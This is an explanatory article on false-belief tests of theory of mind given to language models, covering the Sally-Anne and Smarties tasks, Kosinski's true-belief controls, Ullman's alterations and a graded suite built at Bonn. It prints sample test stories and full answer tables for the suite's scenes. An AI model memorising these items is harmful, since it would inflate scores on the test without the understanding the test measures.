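# Grading False-Belief Tests for Language Models by Complexity Class

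## What is a false-belief test, and how is it given to a language model?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or feel. Psychologists have long tested for it in young children with false-belief tests, in which a character in a short story comes to believe something untrue and the child has to say what that character thinks or will do. In recent years researchers have given the same stories to large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers also rewrite each story in several fixed ways and score the models separately on each kind of change. A group of stories changed in the same way is called a complexity class, a term unrelated to the complexity classes of computer science.

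The belief has to be false so that the correct answer about the belief differs from the facts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made this argument in 1978, when they commented on a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Bloom and German (2000) retell it in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone searching for food. The observer can predict that this person will look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering what the person believes. When a belief is true, anyone who states the facts also states the belief correctly.

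### The two classic stories

Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, turned this argument into a test for children. In 1985, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith simplified the test so that autistic children could follow it, and their version is the one commonly used today. Sally leaves a piece of chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move, but a typical three-year-old says the box, where the chocolate really is. A story in which an object is moved while a character is away is called an unexpected-transfer task, and the character whose belief is tested is called the protagonist.

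In Wimmer and Perner's 1983 study, no three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of the failure, because the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

The other classic test, the unexpected-contents task, asks a child about their own earlier belief. An experimenter shows the child a tube of Smarties, a British brand of chocolate sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says Smarties. The experimenter opens the tube to show pencils, puts them back, closes the lid and asks what the child had thought was inside at the start. The right answer is Smarties, but *Pulling smarties out of a bag* (Barreau and Morton, 1999) reports that 70% of three-year-olds say pencils, less than ten seconds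 after saying Smarties. *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (Perner, Leekam and Wimmer, 1987) reports that the younger three-year-olds still had trouble when they remembered the essential facts, and when the experimenters spelled out what one would normally expect and made the question harder to misread. Language models usually get a version that asks about another person, who has seen only the closed container and its label.

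Psychologists often call the unexpected-transfer story the Sally-Anne test and the unexpected-contents story the Smarties test, as Buttelmann and colleagues (2014) do. *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on altered false-belief stories, swaps the two names. It does correctly classify its sample story, in which a woman called Esther finds a paper bag of sweets labelled "vegetables", as unexpected contents.

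Researchers disagree about how much a wrong answer proves. Bloom and German list what a child must do besides reason about a belief: follow two characters, remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. They also cite a test that doesn't involve beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. Three-year-olds fail this test too. They conclude that passing a false-belief test is informative about a child's concepts, but failing one may not be very informative. Success is harder to interpret for language models, because their training text may include many stories about Sally and Anne.

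### From puppet show to prompt

Both tasks can be given as plain text. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve new transfer stories and gave them to GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and to people recruited online. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean is out of the room or while he watches. The story stops mid-sentence ("Sean thinks the book is in the"), and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives "box" and "basket" as the next word. GPT-3 favored the right word 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the people. The human figure excludes 513 of the 1,156 participants, who wrongly answered at least one question about where the object really was.

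The wording of the unfinished sentence also affected GPT-3's answers. The model leaned towards the book's original location when the sentence was "Sean thinks the book is in the", but towards its actual location when the sentence was "Sean goes to get the book from the". Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from the statistics of language that explicit mentions of what someone thinks tend to occur when that person is mistaken. The same model could therefore get different scores on the same story depending on how the final sentence is worded.

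A tester can also ask the model a question instead of giving it text to complete, usually with the possible answers attached. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) did this for most of its tests, and *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a set of 40 false-belief stories as questions with alternative answers. Fixed options are easy to grade, but open questions are harder because a program has to recognize "popcorn," "there is popcorn in the bag" and longer versions as the same answer.

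*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* also gives an example of why a false-belief story by itself is weak evidence. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A when she was out of the room during the move, but it got the answer wrong when she was in the room the whole time, which makes the problem trivial. The paper's explanation is that the model had probably seen the Sally-Anne story and was repeating its answer.

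### Kosinski's eight scenarios

Most later work builds on the design in Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), which is meant to catch this kind of error. It used 40 new tasks, 20 of each type. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the false-belief stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021, so the models are unlikely to have seen these particular texts, though they may still recognize the genre. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes remark that such a story is a classic false-belief test. Its author doubts that recognition alone explains their scores, because the same models also improved on other types of task.

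In one of Kosinski's contents stories, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It holds popcorn and no chocolate, but its label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model then has to finish two sentences, each in a fresh session. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____. The right word is "popcorn", and this tests whether the model has understood the facts. In the other, Sam calls a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ____. The right word is "chocolate", and this tests whether the model can work out her belief. Both words occur equally often in the story, so the model cannot find the answer by counting them.

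Each task then has three true-belief controls, copies of the story with one small change that leaves Sam with a correct belief:

- **Open container:** Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label.
- **Correct label:** the label says "popcorn", and Sam again does not look inside.
- **Informed protagonist:** a cousin phones to tell Sam that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes the cousin.

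In all three, the right answer to the belief question is "popcorn". A model might follow a crude rule instead of reasoning about Sam. The table shows how a few such rules would do on the belief question, which is the easiest way to see what each control adds.

| Rule | False belief | Open container | Correct label | Informed protagonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name what is really in the bag | wrong | right | right | right |
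| Name what is not in the bag | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Repeat the label | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Name the contents if Sam looks inside, otherwise what is not in the bag | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Name the contents if Sam looks inside, otherwise repeat the label | right | right | right | wrong |

The open-container control detects a model that copies the label. The correct-label control cannot detect copying, but it does detect the rule that anyone who cannot see into a bag must be wrong about its contents. Only the informed-protagonist control detects the last rule in the table, that people learn only by looking. The false-belief story is still needed because a model that always states the facts would pass all three controls.

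Kosinski then reversed all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. A model that always favors one word, perhaps because people in its training text like to tell their friends about chocolate, gets the original right and the reversed copy wrong. The originals and reversed copies make eight scenarios with two sentences to complete in each, and a model solves a task only if it completes all 16 correctly. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) later used the same procedure to get 16 items from each altered story.

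The transfer tasks also have controls. In Kosinski's example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. In one control, John is in the room during the move, so a model that always names the first place answers incorrectly. In another, Mark calls John and tells him about the move. In the third, Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and returns it to the basket, so a model that always predicts John will look in the wrong place answers incorrectly.

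A model can answer every belief question in the eight scenarios correctly by following one rule: name the contents if Sam looks inside or somebody tells her, and otherwise repeat the label. One could call this rule a shortcut or a fair summary of how people form beliefs about what is in a bag, and answers to stories of this kind cannot distinguish the two. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) accept that the controls are there to exclude simple heuristics, but want researchers to test for other explanations too, such as associative learning.

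### What the models scored

Kosinski ran the 40 tasks on eleven models. The smaller and older models, including GPT-1 and GPT-2, solved none. The GPT-3 model davinci-002 (January 2022) solved 5%. Its successor, davinci-003 (November 2022), and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in PNAS, gives the same figures for the last three models. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks.

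Across the eleven models, scores on the two task types correlated at 0.98, which Kosinski takes as a sign that a single ability underlies both. Eleven models seem too few to support that conclusion. Many of them scored at or near zero on both types and one scored far above the rest, a pattern that can easily produce a correlation this high.

Better evidence comes from feeding GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, which says only that the bag is full of popcorn, GPT-4 had Sam tell her friend about popcorn in almost every run. Its answers began to shift towards chocolate once the false label appeared, and settled on chocolate when the story said that Sam did not look inside. There is no obvious reason to expect this pattern from a model that had only memorized an ending. GPT-4 was less consistent on one of the controls, in which Sam looked into the bag and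 then read the label. It still had her report chocolate in 11.5% of 1,000 runs.

The comparison with children drew most of the attention, but it is the shakiest part of the study. Kosinski equated GPT-4's performance with that of six-year-olds, using averages from a review of 178 studies of children. Those studies typically scored children more leniently, without requiring 16 correct answers in a row, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. The comparison depends heavily on the test's design. In the March 2023 version of the paper, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, which had no true-belief controls, davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks and matched six-year-olds. On the final test, the same model solved 5%, well below the average three-year-old. Its successor, davinci-003, fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories on reviewers'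 advice, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4 fell much less, from 95% to 75%.

All these models are now old. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT models with 1,907 people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false-belief tests. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, relay the objection that GPT-4's training data probably included many such tests. By October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reported as a general finding that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes to the format still disrupt their performance. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, was the first to raise that second point against Kosinski's results, after altering two of the 40 stories,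 for instance by making the bag transparent.

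## Why was passing the standard stories not enough?

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* in 2023 in reply to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which still lacked the true-belief controls. He altered two of Kosinski's stories, the popcorn bag and the cat in the basket, in four ways each. These changes should not confuse anyone who understands what other people can know. He tested only davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5. It had done best in that version of Kosinski's paper, at about the level of nine-year-olds, and Ullman expected weaker models to fail wherever it failed.

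Like Kosinski, Ullman had the model finish sentences and recorded the probability of each possible next word. In one altered story, the popcorn bag is still labeled "chocolate" but is made of transparent plastic, so its contents are visible. Sam finds the bag and reads the label. When completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. The figures for the original, opaque bag were 99% and 0%, so the transparent plastic made almost no difference.

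The model gave a different result on a second sentence about the same bag. Given that Sam was delighted with her find and loved eating ____, it favored popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a failure here too, but he later traced it to a stray double space in the story, which had changed the answer to chocolate. That supports his view that the model's success was fragile, but it also means that a single completion is weak evidence.

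GPT-3.5 also favored chocolate when Sam could not read, when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, it chose the basket with 99% probability when asked where Mark thinks the cat is, although Mark had moved the cat to the box himself. Over the eight stories, it favored the wrong word in 15 of 16 sentences about beliefs.

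Some of the stories are less clear than others. In one, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, and John believes him. The story still ends with the original line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a careful reader could take as a hint that John is mistaken.

### Why Ullman gave failures more weight than successes

Ullman expected the objection that a few odd cases should not cancel a good average, and answered it with a comparison to multiplication. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 problems such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then gets 213 × 261 completely wrong. Its average is above 99%, but nobody should conclude that it has learned to multiply. A general method would also work on larger numbers, so the one failure suggests that the machine memorized the answers to the small problems.

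He also argued that researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind. People readily see minds where there are none, and a fluent chatbot makes that mistake easy.

Kosinski had argued that either the models have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists should rethink them. Ullman's first answer was that the models did not really pass. His second, meant to hold even if later models pass every test, was that people judge minds partly by what produces the behavior, which is why it isn't rude to ignore a recorded message that wishes you a nice day. A psychologist can therefore trust the test with children, who learn from far less text, and still doubt that a model that passes it has theory of mind.

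If, as this second answer implies, no set of correct answers could ever count in a model's favor, researchers can't settle the question with the stories and would need evidence about how the model arrives at its answers.

### The "Clever Hans" stress tests

Eight stories and one model cannot show how common such failures are. Natalie Shapira and colleagues studied this in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended hints. They tested 15 models on six sets of social-reasoning problems, and no model did well on all six. One set was about people who say something tactless without realizing it. The best model answered every question about a story correctly for only 27% of those stories, slightly below the 30% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

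Another of the six sets extended Ullman's method to all 40 of Kosinski's original stories. One researcher wrote up to four altered versions of each story, and a second checked them. With the originals and some added true-belief stories, the set has 183 items, 110 about unexpected contents and 73 about unexpected transfer. The GPT models chose from fixed answers after seeing one worked example from a different set.

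GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unaltered transfer stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the object lay on the containers instead of in them. An older model, davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two changes. Guessing between two places would give about 50%, so a score of zero means that GPT-4 gave the familiar Sally-Anne answer every time. A reader could not tell this from GPT-4's average over the whole set, which was 75%.

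GPT-4 also did much worse on stories from another source, scoring 87% on Kosinski's transfer stories but 52% on a set in which some stories leave out or repeat information. The 52% excludes the harder questions about what one character thinks another believes.

Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models have some ability but rely heavily on shortcuts. They suggest two reasons for the errors. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may favour surprising endings, but the right answer in most of the altered stories is unsurprising. Training newer models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as important, including a label that Sam can't read. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

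They gave failures more weight than Ullman did. In their view, a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general, and passing one task does not prove that a model has it. They recommend scoring each type of question separately and judging a test's difficulty by the lowest score.

### How much can word statistics explain?

A model might also pass the standard stories because certain words tend to occur together, without any general grasp of who knows what. The best evidence comes from Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They took the 12 transfer stories that Trott and others had written for GPT-3 in 2022, each in 16 versions, and gave them to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. As before, they compared the probabilities of the object's first and final locations, this time by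 subtracting their logarithms. They called a model sensitive to the character's knowledge if this difference reliably depended on whether the character was present for the move.

Fourteen of the 41 models, or 34%, passed that test. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above chance. The best models scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study, and so still did worse than people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The link with size was loose, since the best models had 13 billion parameters and did better than some with 32 billion. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training to follow instructions had a clear effect.

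Trott and colleagues then asked how well the models' probabilities predicted people's answers. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers from passage to passage. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for all 41 models, so the probabilities did not fully capture how this affected people's answers.

Like GPT-3, people tend to favour the object's original location when the final sentence contains "thinks", and the size of this effect in people was close to the average across the 41 models. Models therefore seem able to learn this habit from text alone, but these models only partly learned to follow who saw what.

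The study did not include the leading commercial models, which might do better, so it does not show how much a system can learn from text at best. Learning from text also may not be a shortcut. Kosinski hypothesizes that theory of mind may emerge in models because their training text is full of people with differing beliefs. The two sides disagree about whether what a model learns this way still works when a story departs from the usual pattern, and the standard stories cannot test that.

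### Does one failure show that an ability is missing?

Kosinski made three replies to Ullman. First, Ullman had picked two tasks out of 40, and failures on a few tasks neither prove that a model can't solve others nor show how often it fails. Second, even a large and careful study could only fail to find theory of mind, not prove its absence. Third, a test-taker can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Poor children once got an intelligence-test item wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was, and GPT-3.5 may not have understood "transparent".

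The first two replies count against Ullman's conclusion that the models have probably learned nothing like theory of mind. They are weaker against his narrower claim that success on the standard stories does not establish a general ability, because a few clear failures are enough to cast doubt on such an ability. The third reply covers only some of the stories, since one can see that Mark knows where he put the cat without knowing anything about materials.

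Ullman's multiplication example also leaves out that someone who knows long multiplication can still get 213 × 261 wrong by dropping a digit. A single error therefore does not distinguish that person from someone who memorized a table. A series of large problems would, because the person who knows the method would get most of them right. Shapira and colleagues supplied a comparable series, and GPT-4's zeros look much more like a systematic error than occasional slips.

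But Ullman had only assumed that people would find the altered stories trivial. In a follow-up to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues tested that assumption. They wrote a standard version and four altered versions of each of three transfer stories, and gave each of the 15 texts to about 50 people, 757 in all. People failed two of the four alterations, the same two on which GPT-4 had scored zero.

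| Change to the transfer story | GPT-4, Shapira and colleagues | People, Strachan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | passed |
| Containers are transparent | 0% | failed |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0% | failed |
| Someone tells the protagonist about the move | 83.3% | passed |
| Question is about the person who moved the object | 68.8% | passed |

In both stories that people failed, the character can learn the truth only after coming back into the room. A reader who says that Lucy will look for the juice where she left it may be picturing the moment before she glances around. That answer is arguably reasonable, so GPT-4's zeros are not good evidence that it lacks something people have. Pang and colleagues had proposed that a model that infers a false belief despite a transparent container has probably been explicitly trained on such tests. But the inference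 is not a reliable sign of training if untrained people make it too.

Ullman has since accepted part of this. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) acknowledge that people also do worse on the altered stories, though the models did significantly worse still. They now warn that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as a story being longer or requiring some physics, and can also pass for unrelated reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

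Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute over whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of "having" it. Those who say models have it mostly point to answers that match people's, while those who deny it use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently. Both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues recommend that test designers state what each story requires besides theory of mind, add control conditions for those requirements, and measure how people do.

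### Why the alterations had to become systematic

The existing tests could not meet that standard. For example, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed when someone told the protagonist about the move, but Shapira and colleagues had scored it at 83.3% on that change. In Strachan's stories, the mover announces the move beforehand, while Shapira and colleagues describe stories in which the protagonist is told that the object has already been moved. One study also used open questions and the other fixed answers. Either difference might explain the gap, as might the particular stories used.

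Ullman's changes are just as hard to separate. His transparent version of the cat story also replaces the basket with a glass chest, and he said that many small changes add up in the story where Sam writes the label herself. A model could fail such a story because of the feature he had in mind, the added length, an unfamiliar object or the position of the label.

To find out what lowers a model's score, a researcher needs matched stories that tell the same plot with and without one change, followed by the same questions. The researcher also needs to repeat that change across several plots. If adding that the bag is transparent lowers the score but adding that it is blue does not, the added length alone cannot be the cause.

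Ullman had chosen not to build a collection like this. He wrote that he could have listed principled ways to vary the stories, but that developers could then train models on any published set, which would raise the models' scores without showing what they had understood.

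## How is one story turned into a graded suite?

Ullman left the systematic set to others, and Nickel and colleagues at the University of Bonn built one in 2024. They wrote seven new false-belief stories, four about unexpected contents and three about unexpected transfer. They then altered each story in up to ten ways, for a total of 68 versions, including the seven originals. A program made 16 scenes from each version, each a short story with one question, for a total of 1,088 scenes. Because every version belongs to a class, a model gets a separate score for each kind of change.

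Both of the group's papers call a base story a "stage". The 2024 paper calls a version a "scenery", while the 2026 paper calls a version a "task" and a scene a "subtask".

### From seven plots to 68 versions

In 2026, Nickel and colleagues printed two versions of one plot in full. In the unaltered version, Esther finds an opaque paper bag that she has never seen before. The bag holds sweets but is labelled "vegetables". She reads the label without opening the bag, so she should expect vegetables.

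The other version belongs to the sentiment class, in which the belief depends on somebody's likes or feelings. The bag becomes a gift box from Esther's parents, with a card that does not name the contents. Esther once told them that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets, so she concludes that the box holds truffles, but it holds licorice. This version has eight sentences instead of five, a different container and different sweets. If a model passed the first version and failed the second, the comparison alone would not show which change caused the failure.

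The table lists the classes and the number of versions in each.

| Class | What changes in the story | Versions | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nothing | 7 | 112 |
| Transparent container | The protagonist can see inside | 7 | 112 |
| Preposition | The object is on the container, not in it | 5 | 80 |
| Uninformative label | The protagonist cannot understand the label | 4 | 64 |
| Late label | The protagonist labeled or filled the container | 7 | 112 |
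| Other character's belief | The question is about someone else | 7 | 112 |
| Automatic change | The object changes by itself | 5 | 80 |
| Unrelated information | The story has extra, irrelevant details | 7 | 112 |
| Induction | The protagonist expects what past experience suggests | 6 | 96 |
| Untrustworthy testimony | A known trickster makes a misleading claim | 6 | 96 |
| Sentiment | The belief follows from likes or feelings | 7 | 112 |
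| **Total** | | **68** | **1,088** |

The version counts are inferred from the published percentages. In the 2024 results, the scores in some classes move in steps of 14.29%, or one seventh, which suggests seven versions. Steps of 16.67% suggest six versions, and steps of 20% suggest five. The 2026 results are consistent with these counts. In the uninformative-label class, for example, every model's score on the false-belief scenes is a multiple of 12.5%, or one eighth, which fits four versions with two such scenes each.

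The first five altered classes in the table come from Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In another of Ullman's alterations, a trusted friend tells Sam what is in the popcorn bag. That change has no class of its own because the 16 scenes made from every version already include some in which the protagonist learns the truth from someone else.

With seven plots and 11 classes, the suite would have 77 versions if every class suited every plot, but nine are missing. *Understanding Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an anonymous workshop submission about the same suite, counts 42 contents versions and 26 transfer versions. The four contents plots are therefore missing two of their 44 possible versions, and the three transfer plots are missing seven of their 33.

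Three of the gaps probably exist because a transfer story like Sally and Anne's works without a label, so the protagonist has nothing to misread. The uninformative-label class has four versions, presumably one for each contents plot. Ullman had also changed labels only in the popcorn story.

Other classes depend on the objects in the plot. Automatic change needs an object that changes by itself, so one version uses mangoes, which ripen, where a ring or a book would not work. Moving an object from inside a container to the top of it is a problem in a contents story, where the protagonist is supposed to rely on the label. Mangoes lying on a box are in plain view, and the box's label no longer seems to describe them. Even so, at least one contents story, about a character called Charlie, includes this move.

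Some classes cover all seven plots only because the authors changed more of the story. Ullman asked about a second person's belief in the cat story, where Mark was already part of the plot. But Esther is alone with her bag, so a version about someone else's belief has to introduce that person. The late-label class also has seven versions, although transfer stories usually have no labels. The authors may have fitted it to those plots by having the protagonist fill the container without labeling it, a case the class definition includes.

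### Sixteen scenes from one version

The program follows Kosinski's procedure and makes the scenes by combining three choices. The first is the condition, which is either a false belief or one of the three controls in which the belief is true. The second is whether to swap the two key words, here "sweets" and "vegetables", throughout the story. The third is whether to ask about the protagonist's belief or about the facts. These choices give 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 scenes.

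The table below shows the procedure's answers for Esther's paper bag. Each row is one story with two questions, so the eight rows make 16 scenes.

| Condition | In the bag | Label | What does Esther think is in the bag? | What is really in the bag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: she only reads the label | sweets | vegetables | vegetables | sweets |
| Correct label: she only reads the label | sweets | sweets | sweets | sweets |
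| Informed: someone she believes tells her the contents | sweets | vegetables | sweets | sweets |
| Open bag: she looks inside | sweets | vegetables | sweets | sweets |
| False belief, swapped | vegetables | sweets | sweets | vegetables |
| Correct label, swapped | vegetables | vegetables | vegetables | vegetables |
| Informed, swapped | vegetables | sweets | vegetables | vegetables |
| Open bag, swapped | vegetables | sweets | vegetables | vegetables |

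Each word is the right answer in eight of the 16 scenes, so a model that always answers "sweets" scores 50%. But only two scenes ask what Esther thinks when she is mistaken. A model that ignored her and always named the real contents would get the other 14 right, or 87.5%. A model can therefore have a high average over all the scenes without ever attributing a false belief to anyone.

The workshop submission treats one scene in each version as the main question and the other 15 as "sanity checks". In the 2026 paper, Nickel and colleagues report the false-belief scenes separately, and their percentages are consistent with two such scenes per version, the main question and its swapped copy. That makes 136 in the whole suite.

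Swapping also helps separate the effect of the label from the effect of the contents. The original false-belief story and the swapped correct-label story both have a bag labeled "vegetables" that Esther does not open. She should expect vegetables in both, and only the correct answer about what the bag contains differs. If a model's answer to the belief question changes between the two stories, the real contents are influencing what it attributes to Esther.

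An alteration can change the answers in the table. If the bag is transparent, Esther can see the sweets, so her belief is true even in the scenes meant to test a false belief. All 16 answers then match the real contents, provided the controls work as before. A model that always named the contents would score 100% on this version without considering Esther. It would fail the two false-belief scenes in the unaltered version, so a good score on the transparent version means little without a good score on the unaltered one.

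Some plots also make swapping awkward. In the automatic-change example, Charlie buys green mangoes and does not know that mangoes turn red as they ripen. If the program swapped only the colors, Charlie would have red mangoes that ripen to green. A model might then answer incorrectly because it relied on facts about real mangoes, not because it misjudged Charlie's beliefs.

Some of the 2026 scores do not fit the full number of scenes. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 96.2% on the unaltered versions, which matches 100 out of 104 but no whole number out of the expected 112. The other classes with seven versions also fit 104 scored scenes, and the induction class fits 88 instead of 96. The remaining classes fit the expected totals.

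The researchers discarded answers in a faulty format, but that is unlikely to have removed exactly eight scenes from the same classes for several models. A simpler explanation is that one base story had only eight usable scenes in each of its versions. If so, the reported accuracies are based on about 1,032 scenes, not 1,088. The difference would be too small to affect the averages much, but one plot would count for less than the others.

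### What the protagonist believes after each sentence

Each version also comes with hand annotations of what the protagonist believes after each sentence. In the unaltered Esther story, her belief about the bag's contents is "unknown" after each of the first four sentences. The reader learns from the second sentence that the bag holds sweets and from the third that its label reads "vegetables", but Esther knows neither yet. Her belief becomes "vegetables" in the fifth sentence, when she reads the label.

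In the gift-box version, Esther's belief stays "unknown" while she shakes the box and reads the card. It becomes "chocolate truffles" in the sixth sentence, which describes what she had told her parents about her tastes. It does not change in the seventh, where the reader learns that the box holds licorice.

Researchers can use this record to check a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer, if they ask the model to state the protagonist's belief after each sentence. Nickel and colleagues give an example in which a model first writes "sweets", then "vegetables", and finally answers "vegetables". The first step is wrong because it gives the protagonist information that only the reader has, but a test that graded only the answer would miss this mistake because the answer is right.

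Some sentences allow more than one reading, so the annotation for each sentence is a set of acceptable beliefs. A set with two members means that a grader should accept either belief, not that the protagonist is torn between them. A model's choices must also be consistent from one sentence to the next. Suppose a story leaves open whether Esther overheard a remark about the bag. A model could assume that she did or that she didn't, but it could not treat her as having heard the remark in one sentence and, for no reason, as ignorant of it in the next.

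In the two printed examples, every set has a single member, and at least one of these judgments is debatable. When Esther shakes the gift box, she realizes it contains small pieces, such as truffles or licorice. The annotators kept "unknown", which is reasonable because she can't yet tell what the pieces are. But a model that wrote "truffles or licorice" would also describe her state of mind fairly well.

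The annotations also depend heavily on what the annotators assume a character has noticed. The same paper opens with a shortened version of the bag story, in which the belief becomes "vegetables" as soon as the text mentions the label. In the full version, the belief changes only when Esther reads the label. Both choices make sense, because the short version has no separate sentence about reading. But a model that applied the short version's convention to the full story would get the right answer with an error in its reasoning.

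### Guarding against shortcuts and leaked answers

Nickel and colleagues, like Kosinski, balanced how often the two key words occur. "Sweets" and "vegetables" occur twice each in the unaltered Esther story, and "truffles" and "licorice" occur three times each in the gift-box version. The balancing probably explains the slightly odd detail that Esther tells her parents she enjoys truffles and no other sweets, "not even licorice".

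Equal counts are harder to achieve in a transfer story, where characters keep handling the containers. In Kosinski's cat story, "basket" occurs four times and "box" three times. A model that simply named the more frequent word would correctly say that John will look in the basket. Swapping the words would not reveal this, because the counts swap too, but asking where the cat really is would, because the right answer is the less frequent word. Kosinski's requirement that a model answer all 16 questions correctly therefore gives some protection against uneven counts.

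As a further safeguard, the Bonn authors wrote all the stories themselves, without crowd workers, and left only the 16 scenes to the program. Writing by hand is slow, and they expect it to be too expensive for large datasets, so they suggest that language models could write future stories. That would allow many more than seven plots, but someone would still have to check that each story has one clear answer and that the recorded beliefs are right.

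To keep the scenes out of training data, Nickel and colleagues plan to release them only to researchers who request access for academic purposes. They also ran their 2026 tests on open-weight models using a university computing cluster, so they did not have to send the scenes to a company that trains models. These precautions partly address Ullman's concern that developers could train on any published set. But developers could still train on the sample stories printed in the papers, or write new stories to fit the published descriptions of the ten classes. A model trained on these new stories could do well on the suite without having seen any of its scenes.

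## What is tested by changing what a character can see, read or remember?

A model can answer every belief question in Kosinski's popcorn task correctly by naming the contents if Sam looks inside or somebody tells her, and otherwise repeating the label. The five classes that Nickel and colleagues took from *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* are useful because they make such rules fail. The bag becomes transparent, the sweets lie on top of it, the character cannot read, the character filled the bag herself, or the question is about somebody else. Repeating the label is now wrong, even though nobody opens the bag or explains anything.

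Keller and Eisenmann describe Ullman's changes as removing the protagonist's false belief, which is true of most of them. A character who can see the sweets, or who packed them, knows what the contents are. The exception is the character who cannot read, because that character has no reason to believe anything in particular about the contents.

### One bag in three versions

Esther's story has five sentences, and in the unaltered version her paper bag is opaque. For the transparent version, Nickel and colleagues replaced each mention of an opaque bag with a transparent one and adjusted the rest of the text where necessary. In the preposition class, "in" becomes "on", so the sweets would lie on the bag. The table lists Esther's beliefs in all three versions. The beliefs in the opaque column match their annotations. Those in the other two columns are based on the same method and assume that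 Esther notices whatever is in plain view.

| Sentence | Opaque bag | Transparent bag | Sweets on an opaque bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Esther finds a bag that is new to her | Sees only the outside; no belief about the contents | Sees the contents, though the reader doesn't know yet what they are | Sees what is on the bag, though the reader doesn't know yet what it is |
| 2. The narrator mentions the sweets | Sees nothing new; no belief | Believes there are sweets in the bag | Believes there are sweets on the bag |
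| 3. The narrator mentions the label, "vegetables" | Has not read it; no belief | Still believes sweets | Still believes sweets |
| 4. She does not open the bag | No belief | No change, since she can see in anyway | No change, since the sweets are outside |
| 5. She reads the label | Believes there are vegetables in the bag | Still believes sweets, and knows the label is wrong | Still believes there are sweets on the bag, and may expect vegetables inside it |

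When the bag is transparent, Esther has a belief about its contents from the first sentence, before the reader knows what that belief is. An annotator who marked her belief "unknown" after that sentence would be recording the reader's ignorance rather than Esther's.

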